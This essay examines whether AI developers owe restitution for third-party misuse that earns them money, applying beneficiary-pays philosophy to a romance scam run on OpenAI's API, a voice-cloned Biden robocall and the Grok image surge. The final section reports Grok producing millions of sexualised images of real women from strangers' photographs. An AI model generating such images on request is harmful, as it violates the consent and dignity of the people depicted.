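# Do AI developers owe anything for third-party misuse that benefits them commercially?

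## How a developer can gain from other people's misuse

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam that ran partly on OpenAI's own models until the company banned it. A group of ChatGPT accounts and one business customer, very likely operating from Cambodia, posed as a dating service for Indonesian men and were "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". The business customer used OpenAI's API, which lets other people's software send requests to a model. The report gives no figure for what this customer paid, but API customers ordinarily pay for what they use, so some of the scammers' money presumably reached OpenAI before the ban.

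This is an instance of third-party misuse, which is wrongful harm that someone other than a model's developer does with the model, usually against the terms of use. The developer is the company that trained the model and releases it or sells access to it. If a developer helps with such a wrong, or carelessly lets it happen, ordinary moral and legal ideas already give it a duty to put things right. It is harder to say whether a developer that did neither has a duty just because it earned something from the misuse. According to what philosophers call the beneficiary pays principle, benefiting from a wrong can by itself create a duty. Butt, in *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'*, defends this principle for "the involuntary receipt of benefits stemming from injustice". To ask whether it applies to AI companies, one first needs to know who stands between the developer and the harm,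 and what the developer gains.

### The supply chain

Sometimes the person misusing a model deals directly with its developer. When a scammer types into ChatGPT, OpenAI can read the prompts and close the account. Its investigators saw daily reports in which the scammers gave each target a "kill" value, their estimate of how much they could eventually take. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it disrupted each operation, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and passed intelligence to authorities and other companies where appropriate. Even with direct access, a developer sees only part of an operation. OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers typed and could not verify the income they mentioned. It also found that such groups seldom keep to one platform and may use several companies' models.

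A reseller is a business that buys or licenses access to a model and sells it on, often inside its own app. The requests reach the developer under the app's account, so the developer may see the text without knowing who wrote it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that apps attach a scrambled code for each end user. Some intermediaries support this. For example, Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how a business can pass the codes through Vercel's service to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. With a code, OpenAI can block one person, such as someone whose requests about biology look dangerous. OpenAI also warns that the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations, which would affect the app's innocent customers too.

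Large cloud companies also resell models, and how much of their customers' use the developer can see depends on the contract. Amazon sells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Bedrock customers could use it only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which could keep them for 30 days and have people review them, the security research firm Securosis (2026) reported. A later document from Amazon's cloud division, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, describes a different arrangement. Amazon keeps the traffic for up to 30 days, its own staff may review whatever the automatic filters flag, and the developer receives none of the stored text. Amazon can suspend customers who break the rules. Details may vary by region, but a developer can evidently lose access to this traffic when the terms change.

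Fine-tuners train an existing model further to change what it does. Many do this on the developer's computers, and *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) points out that the developer then earns money from the fine-tuning itself. The developer can also withdraw the altered model. But anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and a copy on someone else's machine sends nothing back to the developer, who cannot recall it. One user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement described covert influence operations that used locally run models, especially Chinese ones.

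*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" for this general condition, in which a company sees little past its direct contractual partners. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) draws from this the moral conclusion that putting the whole regulatory burden on one party would make that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that a safeguard inside the model can stop prohibited content more reliably than separate safeguards in every product built on it. A developer may therefore be unable to identify a single misuser and still be the company best placed to make a type of misuse harder.

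### Four kinds of gain

The most obvious gain is fees, such as those scammers pay to use a developer's API. Misuse through a reseller can also produce fees. If an app pays the developer for each image, the developer earns money from every abusive image, even though the abuser has never dealt with the developer. The developer also collects fees when a customer fine-tunes a model for fraud.

Misuse can also bring attention and market share. People try a model because they hear it will produce what its rivals refuse, and some stay for other purposes. This may have happened when users made sexualised images with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Adult uses account for "well over half" of Grok's traffic, according to a report covered by the technology site Engadget (Bell, 2026, *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*). Much adult material wrongs nobody,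 so the figure doesn't measure misuse, but it suggests how much traffic a permissive product can attract. The effect may last among business customers because, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes, developers that bundle tools with their models can make it hard to leave.

Misuse can also provide training data. If a developer trains new models on its users' conversations, a scam like the Indonesian one would supply flirtatious messages in colloquial Indonesian, along with the scammers' requests for changes, which might make the next model slightly better at the language. A developer can also learn from misuse what its safeguards miss, which is how Anthropic reports using it. A developer gets neither benefit from traffic that stays with a reseller.

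The remaining gain is the money a developer saves by not building safeguards. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company runs classifiers, programs that detect and block output related to biological weapons. In some models they account for close to 5% of the total cost of inference, or running the model for customers. For a developer that spends $200 million a year on inference, that would come to about $10 million. Amodei worries that companies could save money by removing such classifiers, since nothing requires them to keep them. *Position* (2026), a paper about developers that train on copyrighted work without a licence, treats this kind of saving as a gain. It argues that avoided cost is the best measure of what those developers gained, drawing on unjust enrichment, the branch of law that makes people give up gains they have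 no right to keep. That reasoning may not carry over to safeguards, because a developer owes a licence fee to a particular copyright holder but doesn't owe the cost of safeguards to anyone in particular.

### Grounds for a duty, and what the duty might require

Writers on climate change also ask who should pay, and Heyward (2021), in *Is the beneficiary pays principle essential in climate justice?*, sets out their three usual answers: those who contributed to the problem, those who are able to pay, and those who benefited. For AI misuse, the corresponding grounds are fault, ability to help, and benefit. Fault here covers causing a harm, aiding it, or negligently failing to prevent it. It corresponds only loosely to contribution in the climate case, because a country can contribute to warming in excusable ignorance.

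The grounds often coincide in one company, which makes them easy to confuse, but they can also occur separately. A laboratory that gives away an untested model, earns nothing, and sees it used for extortion may be at fault without having benefited. A search company that had no part in making an abusive image may be best able to keep it from spreading. A developer with careful safeguards may collect a year of subscription fees from a fraudster whom no reasonable check would have caught. Of these cases, benefit is the only ground in the fraudster's, so that is where the beneficiary pays principle would have to justify an obligation by itself.

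Heyward also distinguishes deciding who owes from deciding how much they owe, and a different principle can be used for each. By her account, the philosopher Simon Caney assigns climate costs to polluters but holds that those who were excusably ignorant owe no more than the benefits they received. A rule for AI developers could likewise use fault to decide who owes and cap the amount at what they gained from the misuse.

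What a developer might owe also varies. Disgorgement means giving up the developer's gain, while repair means making good the victim's loss, so the amounts owed can differ. Disavowal means refusing, in conduct as well as in words, to endorse, invite or go on profiting from the misuse.

A case from 2024 shows that a developer's gain from misuse can be far smaller than the cost of repairing the harm. Two days before the New Hampshire presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in an imitation of President Biden's voice, which falsely suggested that voting in the primary would bar them from voting in November. Ramer (2024) reported in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* that the political consultant behind the call had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The magician used ElevenLabs software and said he spent less than 20 minutes and $1, according to PolitiFact.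 Disgorgement by ElevenLabs could hardly have exceeded that dollar, while repair would have meant reaching thousands of misled voters before the polls closed, which would have cost far more. The company did ban the account, according to Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account*. A ban disavows the misuse and stops future fees, but it doesn't return past ones.

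The difference between disgorgement and repair matters most when no victim can be paid. *The Beneficiary Pays Principle and Strict Liability* (Couto, 2018) describes two versions of the beneficiary's duty. In the victim-centred version, the duty to hand over the benefit lapses if the victims have already been compensated, are no longer there, or cannot be identified. In the beneficiary-centred version, the beneficiary must give up the gain regardless, because it is tainted. If a developer earned $50,000 in fees from a scam whose victims nobody can trace, it could keep the money under the first version but not under the second.

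### Two causal questions

Discussions of AI misuse often confuse whether the developer's conduct caused the harm with whether the harm caused the developer's gain. Couto illustrates the difference with a traffic accident. Someone pushes Betty into the road, and Adam, riding his motorcycle with due care, hits her. Her injuries keep her from a job interview, and the only other candidate, Jennifer, gets the job that Betty would have won. Adam and Jennifer are both innocent, but Adam is at the "incipient end" of a causal chain that leads to Betty's injury, while Jennifer is at the "recipient end" of a chain that leads from it. Betty would seek compensation from Adam under strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, and from Jennifer under the beneficiary pays principle.

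A developer that releases a free model, which criminals then use for fraud, resembles Adam if it earns nothing from the model. If a rival's model causes a scandal and the rival's customers switch to the developer's model, the developer resembles Jennifer, because it gains from a wrong to which it contributed nothing. A developer that sells access to scammers may both contribute to a wrong and gain from it.

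The developer's sale may only seem to contribute to the harm. Couto uses a common test of causation, under which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. If the scammers could have robbed the same people with a competitor's model, then by that test the developer's sale made no difference to the victims, though the developer still received the fee only because of the scam. Something similar has happened. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. In the Indonesian scam, OpenAI judged that targeted social media advertisements were a key driver of engagement. OpenAI has an interest in that judgement, but if it is right, the companies that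 sold the advertisements also contributed to the harm and took the scammers' money.

When a scammer uses a model, the same wrongful scheme produces both the victim's loss and the developer's fee, but the loss doesn't produce the fee, because the scammer pays for the generated text whether or not anybody falls for it. Duus-Otterström (2017), in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, calls such a link between victim and beneficiary a "common source", and philosophers disagree about whether it has any moral weight. Whether a developer gained fees from misuse therefore depends on whether the wrongful use brought the money in.

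### Revenue from misusers and gain from misuse

Wrongdoers don't use everything they buy for wrongdoing. Workers in the Indonesian scam used ChatGPT to write to victims, but also to analyse accounts, solve technical problems and, in isolated cases, get tax advice. The account analysis was arguably part of the fraud, but the tax advice probably wasn't, and the workers who asked for it might have paid for a subscription anyway.

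To separate the two one needs a baseline, the situation without the misuse, against which to measure the gain:

gain from misuse = developer's position with the misuse − developer's position without it

Suppose a scammer pays a developer $1,000, of which $300 is for ordinary work they would have bought anyway. The misuse brought in the other $700. If the computing for it cost $400, the developer is $300 better off than it would have been without the misuse. If an investigation then costs $500, the developer ends up $200 worse off. A developer can also gain more than misusers pay it, since publicity about a misuse may attract paying customers who have done nothing wrong.

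This is the counterfactual sense of benefit, in which people benefit from something only if it leaves them better off than they would otherwise have been. Duus-Otterström contrasts it with an actual-sequence sense, in which people benefit from a wrong if it produced some good that they ended up with. The invented developer received $700 through the scam, so it benefited in the actual-sequence sense, even though it lost money overall.

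Savings on safeguards are hard to count as a gain from misuse on this baseline, because a developer without classifiers would have saved just as much if nobody had misused the model. The saving appears only against a different baseline, in which the developer built the safeguards, and it is then a gain from the developer's own omission. Duus-Otterström raises a similar difficulty about climate change, where the benefits of past emissions are probably not the same as the benefits of the international failure to prevent them, and may have gone to different people.

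## Philosophers' test cases: does an innocent beneficiary owe anything?

Suppose a developer learns that it gained $300 from a fraud that it didn't knowingly help and couldn't reasonably have stopped. It owes someone that money only if gaining from a wrong can create a debt by itself. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly by inventing small cases in which someone gains from a wrong they had no part in.

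### The repaved driveway

The argument started with preferential hiring. Judith Jarvis Thomson wrote in 1973 that young white men might fairly bear some of the costs of policies that favoured black and female applicants. She allowed that few of these men had wronged anyone, but said they had profited from the community's wrongs. Robert Fullinwider replied in 1975 that her argument relied on a bad principle, "he who benefits from a wrong shall pay for the wrong". His counterexample to it has been central to the debate since Butt took it up in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007).

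A homeowner goes on holiday. His neighbour has paid a construction company in advance to repair the neighbour's driveway, and has left the workers a note describing it. An enemy of the neighbour swaps the note for one that describes the homeowner's driveway. The workers follow the new note, and the homeowner returns to a repaired driveway. If the enemy has vanished, does the homeowner owe his neighbour for the work?

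Fullinwider thinks paying would be admirable but not a duty, because the homeowner never asked for the drive and had no chance to refuse it. But he allows that people who "knowingly and voluntarily" benefit from wrongs done to others may owe something, since they may be "less than innocent". Companies seldom acquire revenue the way the homeowner acquired his drive, so this exception may matter more for developers than the homeowner's case does.

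Butt thinks the example persuades people because it seems to offer only two options, paying the full cost or paying nothing. Suppose the neighbour spent £500 on the work, and the homeowner would have refused it at that price but gladly paid £200. If he now pays £500, he is £300 worse off by his own reckoning than if the enemy had never interfered, so he becomes a victim too. If he pays £200, he loses nothing overall and his neighbour recovers part of the loss. Butt concludes that innocent beneficiaries can owe something, but never more than their net gain, and that they may owe nothing if the wrongdoer compensates the victim in full.

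Under this rule the developer would owe at most its $300. Some defenders of the beneficiary pays principle find this too lenient. Barry and Kirby (2017), in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, discuss white-owned businesses in South Africa which argued that they would have done better overall without apartheid. Barry and Kirby think that even if this was true, the businesses owed something for the particular profits apartheid brought them. A developer that kept the fees from misuse but lost money on it overall would be in a similar position.

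The homeowner may sincerely dislike his new driveway, and no outsider can prove him wrong. For this reason, Butt doubts that courts could enforce such duties in many cases, but he follows the legal scholar Peter Birks in making an exception for money, which is "the very measure of enrichment". A developer cannot plausibly say that it had no use for $300 in fees. It might plausibly say so about a burst of notoriety, or about scam messages that it could train on but would rather not.

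### The island and the argument from condemnation

Butt's own best-known case has higher stakes. Four strangers, A, B, C and D, each farm a quarter of an island, and each needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to survive. A works from dawn to dusk and harvests 700 kilos. The others work five hours a day and harvest 200 each. Then D secretly diverts the underground river, hoping to water her own land at the expense of B and C. She makes a mistake and the water goes to B, who unexpectedly harvests 400 kilos, while C and D harvest nothing. D kills herself, and C will die unless somebody gives her 200 kilos.

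Butt devised the case to extend David Miller's theory that a person can have a duty to help because they caused the trouble, are morally to blame for it, can relieve it, or belong to the same community as the sufferer. Here only the ability to help connects anyone to C, so the duty would fall on A, who has the most to spare. Butt finds this hard to accept, because B's extra 200 kilos came from the same act that ruined C, and B could hand them over and still have the harvest she had expected. He therefore adds benefit to Miller's list of connections.

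The island shows less than one might hope. C will starve unless someone acts, so the only question is who, and benefit may be doing no more than breaking a tie between two possible helpers. A's long working days may also make people reluctant to send her the bill. For cases like the driveway, where the victim is out of pocket but in no danger, Butt needs an argument, and it goes roughly like this:

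1. People who condemn an act because of what it does to its victims are committed to wanting those effects undone, as well as to wishing that the act had never happened.
2. The wrongdoer should undo them, but sometimes cannot or will not.
3. A beneficiary can then undo some of them, by giving up the gain, without ending up worse off than if the wrong had never taken place.
4. A beneficiary who refuses because the wrong happened to be profitable acts against her own judgement of it. As Butt puts it, "The refusal undermines the condemnation."
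5. She therefore owes the victim her net gain, or as much of it as the victim's loss requires.

He gives the example of an inheritance. Parents mean to leave their estate to their child, but an unknown enemy arranges for it to go to someone else. The recipient tells the child that she is sorry and wishes it had never happened, but she keeps the estate. Developers are open to the same criticism. A company whose terms forbid fraud and whose public reports condemn it has already accepted the first step of the argument.

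The limit in step 3 explains why bystanders owe nothing. A rich stranger may condemn the wrong just as sincerely, but paying for it would leave her worse off than if nobody had done it. Step 1 is less clearly true. One can condemn a theft and consistently hold that only the thief should pay for it, as Fullinwider did. In his 2014 defence of the principle, Butt grants that reasoning of this kind might explain an intuition some people already have without giving anyone else a reason to share it.

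### Unchosen benefits and blame

That later paper replaces the driveway with a hedge and removes most of the beneficiary's excuses. The neighbour leaves £1,000 for a topiarist to cut her hedge into a peacock, but the topiarist goes next door because of the enemy's note. The homeowner had wanted a peacock too. Before his holiday he wrote to the same topiarist, offering £1,000 for one, but forgot to post the letter. He comes home delighted and answers the door with the cash in an envelope, only to find his neighbour, who explains what happened and asks for the money. Butt reports that audiences divide sharply, with some thinking the homeowner plainly owes her the money and others strongly denying it.

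Butt suspects that some people who deny that innocent beneficiaries owe compensation are really worried about enforcement. David Hume, whose phrase gave the paper its title, went to court when a contractor billed him for repairs he had never ordered. He argued that tradesmen could otherwise mend any house in Edinburgh and demand payment. One can agree with Hume about the law and still think badly of a homeowner who refuses to pay. Butt borrows an example from Jeffrie Murphy, of a man in a lounge chair who lets a child drown within arm's reach because he won't put down his drink. Even someone who thinks the child had no right to his help will call him "a piece of moral slime". So Butt offers a weaker principle, on which people can be blameworthy for failing to give up what they involuntarily gained from a harmful wrong as compensation. This principle leaves open whether anyone may force them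 to pay.

The drowning child is a much easier case than the hedge, since a life is at stake and the rescue requires no sacrifice, but it shows that people can acquire duties they never chose. Butt also replies more directly to Fullinwider that the homeowner chooses to keep the benefit, despite not having chosen to receive it. In the 2007 article he adds that a beneficiary who does nothing, when clearly nobody else will act, becomes a wrongdoer herself and may then owe more than she gained.

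This reply also covers gains made in ignorance. Barry and Kirby imagine two villages on a river whose fish everyone reasonably believes to be inexhaustible. The upstream village stores its surplus in the snow for years, until the downstream village begins to starve. The upstream villagers did nothing blameworthy, but they still have the fish, and Barry and Kirby think they ought to share them. They would say the same of descendants who merely inherited the store. Similarly, ignorance excuses a developer for accepting money from a scammer it couldn't have detected, but no longer excuses it for keeping the money once its investigators find out.

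### Gains that cannot be handed back

Goodin and Barry's *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others* (2014) uses a case in which the benefit cannot be returned. A fifty-year-old man settling his father's estate discovers that his father bribed a Harvard official to admit him. He would not have got in otherwise, and his life has gone far better because he did. He traces the applicant who was next on the waiting list. That man became a car mechanic, has been in and out of prison, and has been fairly unhappy.

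The son cannot give back an education, so Goodin and Barry hold that he owes its cash equivalent, meaning what it has been worth to him, including the income and connections that depended on it. They then change the numbers to see who should receive the money. If ten students got in through bribes and nobody can tell which of ten rejected applicants each displaced, the students should pay into a fund for the applicants. If there was one bribe, but a fire has destroyed the waiting list and the victim could be any of 1,000 people, the son must still give up his gain, though it is unclear to whom. If ten bribes displaced only one applicant, all ten beneficiaries should give up everything they gained, even though that would be far more than the victim lost. The surplus might pay for policing admissions. Goodin and Barry don't want each beneficiary of a wrong to owe less just because many others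 have benefited too.

Misuse of AI will often resemble the case of the burnt waiting list, because the victims are hard to trace. Goodin argued in a 2013 article on historical wrongs that keeping the proceeds of a wrong is like keeping an object with a tainted title. As Duus-Otterström describes this view, the beneficiary must give up the gain, which goes into society's general pool rather than to the victims in particular.

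When the gain is smaller than the loss, Goodin and Barry agree with Butt that the beneficiary's duty is limited to handing over the gain. If the son was miserable at Harvard and came out only slightly ahead, he owes only that slight gain. The wrongdoer is responsible for the rest, then any accomplices. If none of them can pay, Goodin and Barry suggest using public funds, as schemes that compensate victims of crime do. By this reasoning, if ElevenLabs was faultless, any remedy for the misled voters beyond its own small gain had to come from someone else.

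Goodin and Barry also allow reductions. If the son finds suggestive letters but no cheque, and thinks there is a 30% chance that his $100,000 gain came from a bribe, he might give up $30,000. That figure is bound to be wrong for him, since he owes either everything or nothing. For a developer with thousands of doubtful accounts, the errors would tend to cancel out if its estimates were good, so the rule suits companies better than the individual for whom Goodin and Barry devised it. They would also consider reducing what someone owes if the disruption caused by repayment would outweigh the benefit, although they expect this to happen less often with money than with possessions around which people have built their lives. They require beneficiaries to take all reasonable measures to find out whether their gains came from a wrong, so a company that chose not to investigate wouldn't remain innocent.

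An innocent person doesn't have to give up every gain that follows from a wrong. Suppose someone flies a plane into a building, and you duck into a bar to escape the smoke and meet a stranger with whom you later make a fortune. Goodin and Barry think you can keep the fortune, because nothing the attackers took from their victims has passed to you, even indirectly. This explanation can cover a romance scam, where part of the victim's money may reach the AI developer through the scammer's subscription. But when a man pays out of his salary for fake nude pictures of a colleague, nothing she has lost passes to the developer. It would still be odd to treat his fee like the fortune that began in the bar, because he paid in order to commit the wrong, whereas the business partners met by accident. It might be better to consider what the payment was for as well as whether anything passed from the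 victim.

These writers disagree about whether the wrongdoer must have meant the beneficiary to gain. Butt thinks the case for paying is stronger if the homeowner's own mother swapped the notes for his sake. Goodin and Barry reply that a father's guilty intentions do not pass to his son. Tom Parr makes intention central, arguing that a beneficiary who keeps an intended gain helps complete the wrongdoer's plan. Unterreiner, in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, answers Parr with the case of a crime boss who leaves his profits in trust for his granddaughter. A crooked lawyer embezzles the money and buys vintage cars. The lawyer's gain is against the boss's wishes, yet he has no better claim to the money than the granddaughter had. Scammers hardly ever set out to enrich their software suppliers, so if a duty depended on intention, almost no developer would have one.

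### Is benefiting from a wrong just a kind of luck?

Knight (2013) argues in *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck* that cases like the island support a rival view, luck egalitarianism, equally well. On this view, it is unjust for people to be worse off than others because of luck, as opposed to risks they chose to run. B did nothing to earn her extra crop and C did nothing to lose hers, so luck egalitarians would also tell B to help C, but they would attach no special importance to B having gained from an injustice.

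Knight separates the two views by introducing a bystander who is exactly as well off as the beneficiary, but through natural talent, and an unfortunate person who is exactly as badly off as the victim, but through lack of talent. Under the beneficiary pays principle, the bystander owes nothing and the unfortunate person receives nothing. Suppose the victim and the unfortunate person each have $10,000 a year, and the beneficiary gains $10,000 a year from the wrong. Under the principle, the whole gain goes to the victim, who then has $20,000 while the unfortunate person still has $10,000. Splitting the gain evenly would give them $15,000 each. Knight finds no good reason to treat people so differently when only luck separates them.

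Barry and Kirby answer with a law firm whose senior members make it hard for women to get promoted. Some of the firm's men benefit even though they didn't contribute to the discrimination or even know about it. Luck egalitarians can tell these men to give up their gains, but would let the money go to anybody who is badly off through no fault of their own. Barry and Kirby think the firm's women have a special claim to it. They also reject Knight's complaint that the principle excuses rich people who did not gain from injustice, since such people may have other kinds of duties. For example, a rich town that turns out not to have poisoned the town downstream may still have to help it because the upstream town is rich.

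The law firm case is a persuasive reply, but partly because a man may hold the very job that a woman should have had. Developers' fees seldom correspond so closely to victims' losses. Another of Parr's cases, which Unterreiner recounts, is more like the developers' situation. An embezzler steals equal sums from two people. He gives one person's money to an unsuspecting recipient, who spends it on a circus ticket, and spends the other's on wine for himself. Under the beneficiary pays principle, only the person whose money bought the ticket has a claim against the recipient. A similar problem arises if two women suffer from equally abusive fake images, one set made with an app that pays the developer for each picture and the other with a free model from the same developer, run on the abuser's own computer. Only the first woman could claim anything on the basis that the developer benefited,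 which looks arbitrary from the women's point of view. Parr would let the money that beneficiaries owe go to victims of injustice in general, which for developers might mean a common fund.

Fornaroli (2025), in *On corrective and distributive requirements*, argues that the principle can be defended only as part of distributive justice, which concerns fair shares, not corrective justice, which concerns putting wrongs right. Butt and most of his critics had assumed the opposite. Fornaroli thinks this change affects the sense in which beneficiaries owe anything to victims in particular. It would also bring Butt's and Knight's positions closer together and make a common fund easier to justify.

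Huseby (2015), in *Should the beneficiaries pay?*, rejects the principle outright. According to Barry and Kirby, he agrees that beneficiaries often ought to help victims, but thinks other considerations usually explain why. In the peacock hedge case, for example, some of Butt's readers thought the homeowner should pay because his unposted letter was a sort of contract. Butt therefore tried a version without the letter, in which the homeowner fails to recognise his own hedge, admires it as his neighbour's, and decides he would gladly order one for anything under £2,000. If he still seems to owe her something when he learns the truth, his obligation doesn't depend on the letter.

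Huseby's challenge is harder to meet for companies, because a developer that earns money from misuse has usually also supplied the tool, and is often rich and well placed to help. A test that holds these factors constant would need two equally wealthy developers with equally good safeguards. The same undetectable fraudster uses one company's model on a free trial, pays $1,000 to use the other's, and does equal damage with each. It seems wrong for the second company to keep the $1,000 once it knows about the fraud, while the victims go uncompensated. Its safeguards, wealth and causal role are the same as the first company's, so benefit does seem to matter here. But benefit supports only a claim to the $1,000, and gives no reason to think that the second company must repair more of the damage than the first.

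### What a beneficiary's gain adds to the victim's claim

Butt treats the beneficiary's payment as a contribution towards the victim's loss. Bazargan-Forward (2020), in *What do the Innocent Beneficiaries of Wrongdoing Owe?*, treats it as an additional debt. On this account a wrong forces the victim to provide a service, and she has a claim to the value of that service as well as to damages. If D is the cost of offsetting the damage, V_W what the wrongdoer gained and V_B what the innocent beneficiary gained, then

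victim's total claim = D + V_W + V_B

The wrongdoer owes D + V_W. The beneficiary owes V_B, because the beneficiary's gain made the service worth that much more. Bazargan-Forward counts only "non-generative" benefits, apparently to exclude what beneficiaries later produce by their own work.

In one of his examples, a ton of bricks blocks the way to a river, and someone who wants to reach the water dumps them on the victim's land. Removing them will cost the victim $7,500. A neighbour who knew nothing about the dumping can now get to the river too. If that access is worth $1,000 to the wrongdoer and $300 to the neighbour, the wrongdoer owes $8,500 and the neighbour $300. If the wrongdoer pays, the neighbour would owe nothing on Butt's view, since the victim has no remaining loss. On Bazargan-Forward's view, the neighbour still owes $300.

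This account suits some kinds of AI misuse well. When an app sells sexualised pictures of a real woman, her likeness is part of what the customer pays for, and she never agreed to supply it. The developer's share of the price would be part of the value that others extracted from her. She would have a claim to it even if the buyer never showed the picture to anyone and she lost no money. In other cases, the word "service" fits poorly. A newspaper may sell more copies because of a murder, but few people would say that the victim had worked for it.

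### Benefits that the beneficiary chose

The homeowner, the islander and the Harvard graduate all had their gains before they could do anything about them. Avia Pasternak wrote in 2014 about beneficiaries who have a choice. In her main example, as Unterreiner describes it, a company knowingly contracts with an overseas factory whose bosses violate their workers' rights, and the deal lowers the company's costs. If the factory cannot fully compensate the workers, Pasternak thinks it reasonable to make the company pay them more than it gained from the deal. Innocent beneficiaries need only give up their benefits, but what voluntary beneficiaries owe "could exceed the benefit they derived from the wrong". Her reason is that people have a duty to victims not to benefit from the wrongs done to them, so accepting the benefit is itself a wrong.

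A developer that sells access to its model is more like this company than like the homeowner, because it seeks the revenue. It advertises for customers, sets the price, writes the terms and can close an account. However, Pasternak's company knows what goes on in the factory, while a developer with millions of customers usually doesn't know that a particular one is a scammer, so it hasn't chosen to sell to a scammer just by selling to the public. Suppose a scam ring pays a developer $6,000 before the developer confirms what the accounts are for, and another $4,000 afterwards because it leaves them open. Under Butt's rule, the developer owes at most its net gain from the whole $10,000, provided that it pays promptly once it knows. Pasternak's argument applies fully only to the later period, for which the developer could owe more than $4,000.

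This duty is partly fault-based, since the developer did wrong by carrying on. But the fault was accepting the money, whether or not doing so made the victims worse off. The developer should not have taken the $4,000 even if the ring would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

Unterreiner accepts Pasternak's verdict on the factory but thinks her duty not to benefit from injustice forbids too much. In the film *Thank You for Smoking*, a tobacco lobbyist accuses an anti-smoking campaigner of wanting young cancer patients to die so that his organisation's budget will grow. The accusation is absurd, but the campaigner makes his living from the harm he opposes, and he could have taken a job in insurance instead. Newspapers that attack an unjust president may also gain subscribers because of him. The people who gain most from an injustice are sometimes those most opposed to it, which Unterreiner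 calls the paradox of the benefiting Samaritan. Under a strict duty not to benefit, the campaigner would have to give up money, while someone who had ignored smoking would owe nothing. The duty would also apply to companies that sell software for detecting fake images and to a careful developer whose sales rise after a rival's scandal.

Unterreiner's solution depends on motives. Beneficiaries act wrongly when they choose the benefit and also intend to use the injustice mainly as a means to their own gain. In a second version of the campaigner case, he celebrates rising teenage deaths in his diary because the donations will pay for his holiday in Cancun, and he does owe something. But most companies would owe little under this test. Unterreiner suggests that not aiming at the injustice may be enough to justify some profits, and a developer that sells to everyone and foresees that some buyers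 will be fraudsters isn't aiming at fraud. However, Unterreiner intends the test to supplement the beneficiary pays principle, so victims who still need compensation could claim it under that principle whatever the company's motives.

These cases also differ in where the money comes from, which can be established without a diary. The campaigner's money comes from donors who want less smoking, and the detection company's comes from people trying to protect themselves. Pasternak's company does business with the wrongdoers, and so does a developer that keeps selling to a scam ring after finding out what it is.

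## Users: the sexualised images made with Grok

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs other people had posted. Elon Musk controlled both Grok and X through his AI company, xAI, which had bought X in March 2025. His rocket company, SpaceX, announced in February 2026 that it was buying xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Because xAI owned X, it could gain both from subscriptions and from the traffic the images brought to the network, whereas a developer that only sells a model gains little when abusive images spread on somebody else's website.

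### The surge and the restrictions

xAI launched its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, in August 2025, with a "Spicy" mode for sexual material. Ten days later, fifteen organisations asked US regulators and prosecutors to investigate, in the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025). They thought the new mode might break laws against non-consensual intimate images. At that stage the generator belonged to a separate app, which put some obstacles in the way of using real people's photographs, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026).

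In December, X added the editing tools to its social network. Anyone could ask Grok to change a picture from a stranger's post, and Grok's account would publish the result. One woman replied to a picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission". On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket topped with a woman's undressed body. Conger, Freedman and Thompson found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

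Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and other governments opened investigations. On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still generated images for free. On 14 January the company announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This block also applied to paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), but not to Grok's app or website.

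### Counting the images

Conger and her colleagues at the New York Times produced the more cautious of the two main estimates. They ran 525,000 of the images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to classify the image as sexual or not, and then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

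The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the about 4.6 million that Grok made over eleven days, starting on 29 December. It classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, the full set would include just over three million sexualised images.

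The extra two days add only about 200,000 images, so they explain little of the difference. CCDH also counted men and children, and it included anyone in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions. The Independent reported that almost two million of CCDH's images showed women, so the two estimates for women are close. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over a single day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Times estimate works out at about 8,300 an hour and CCDH's at about 11,400.

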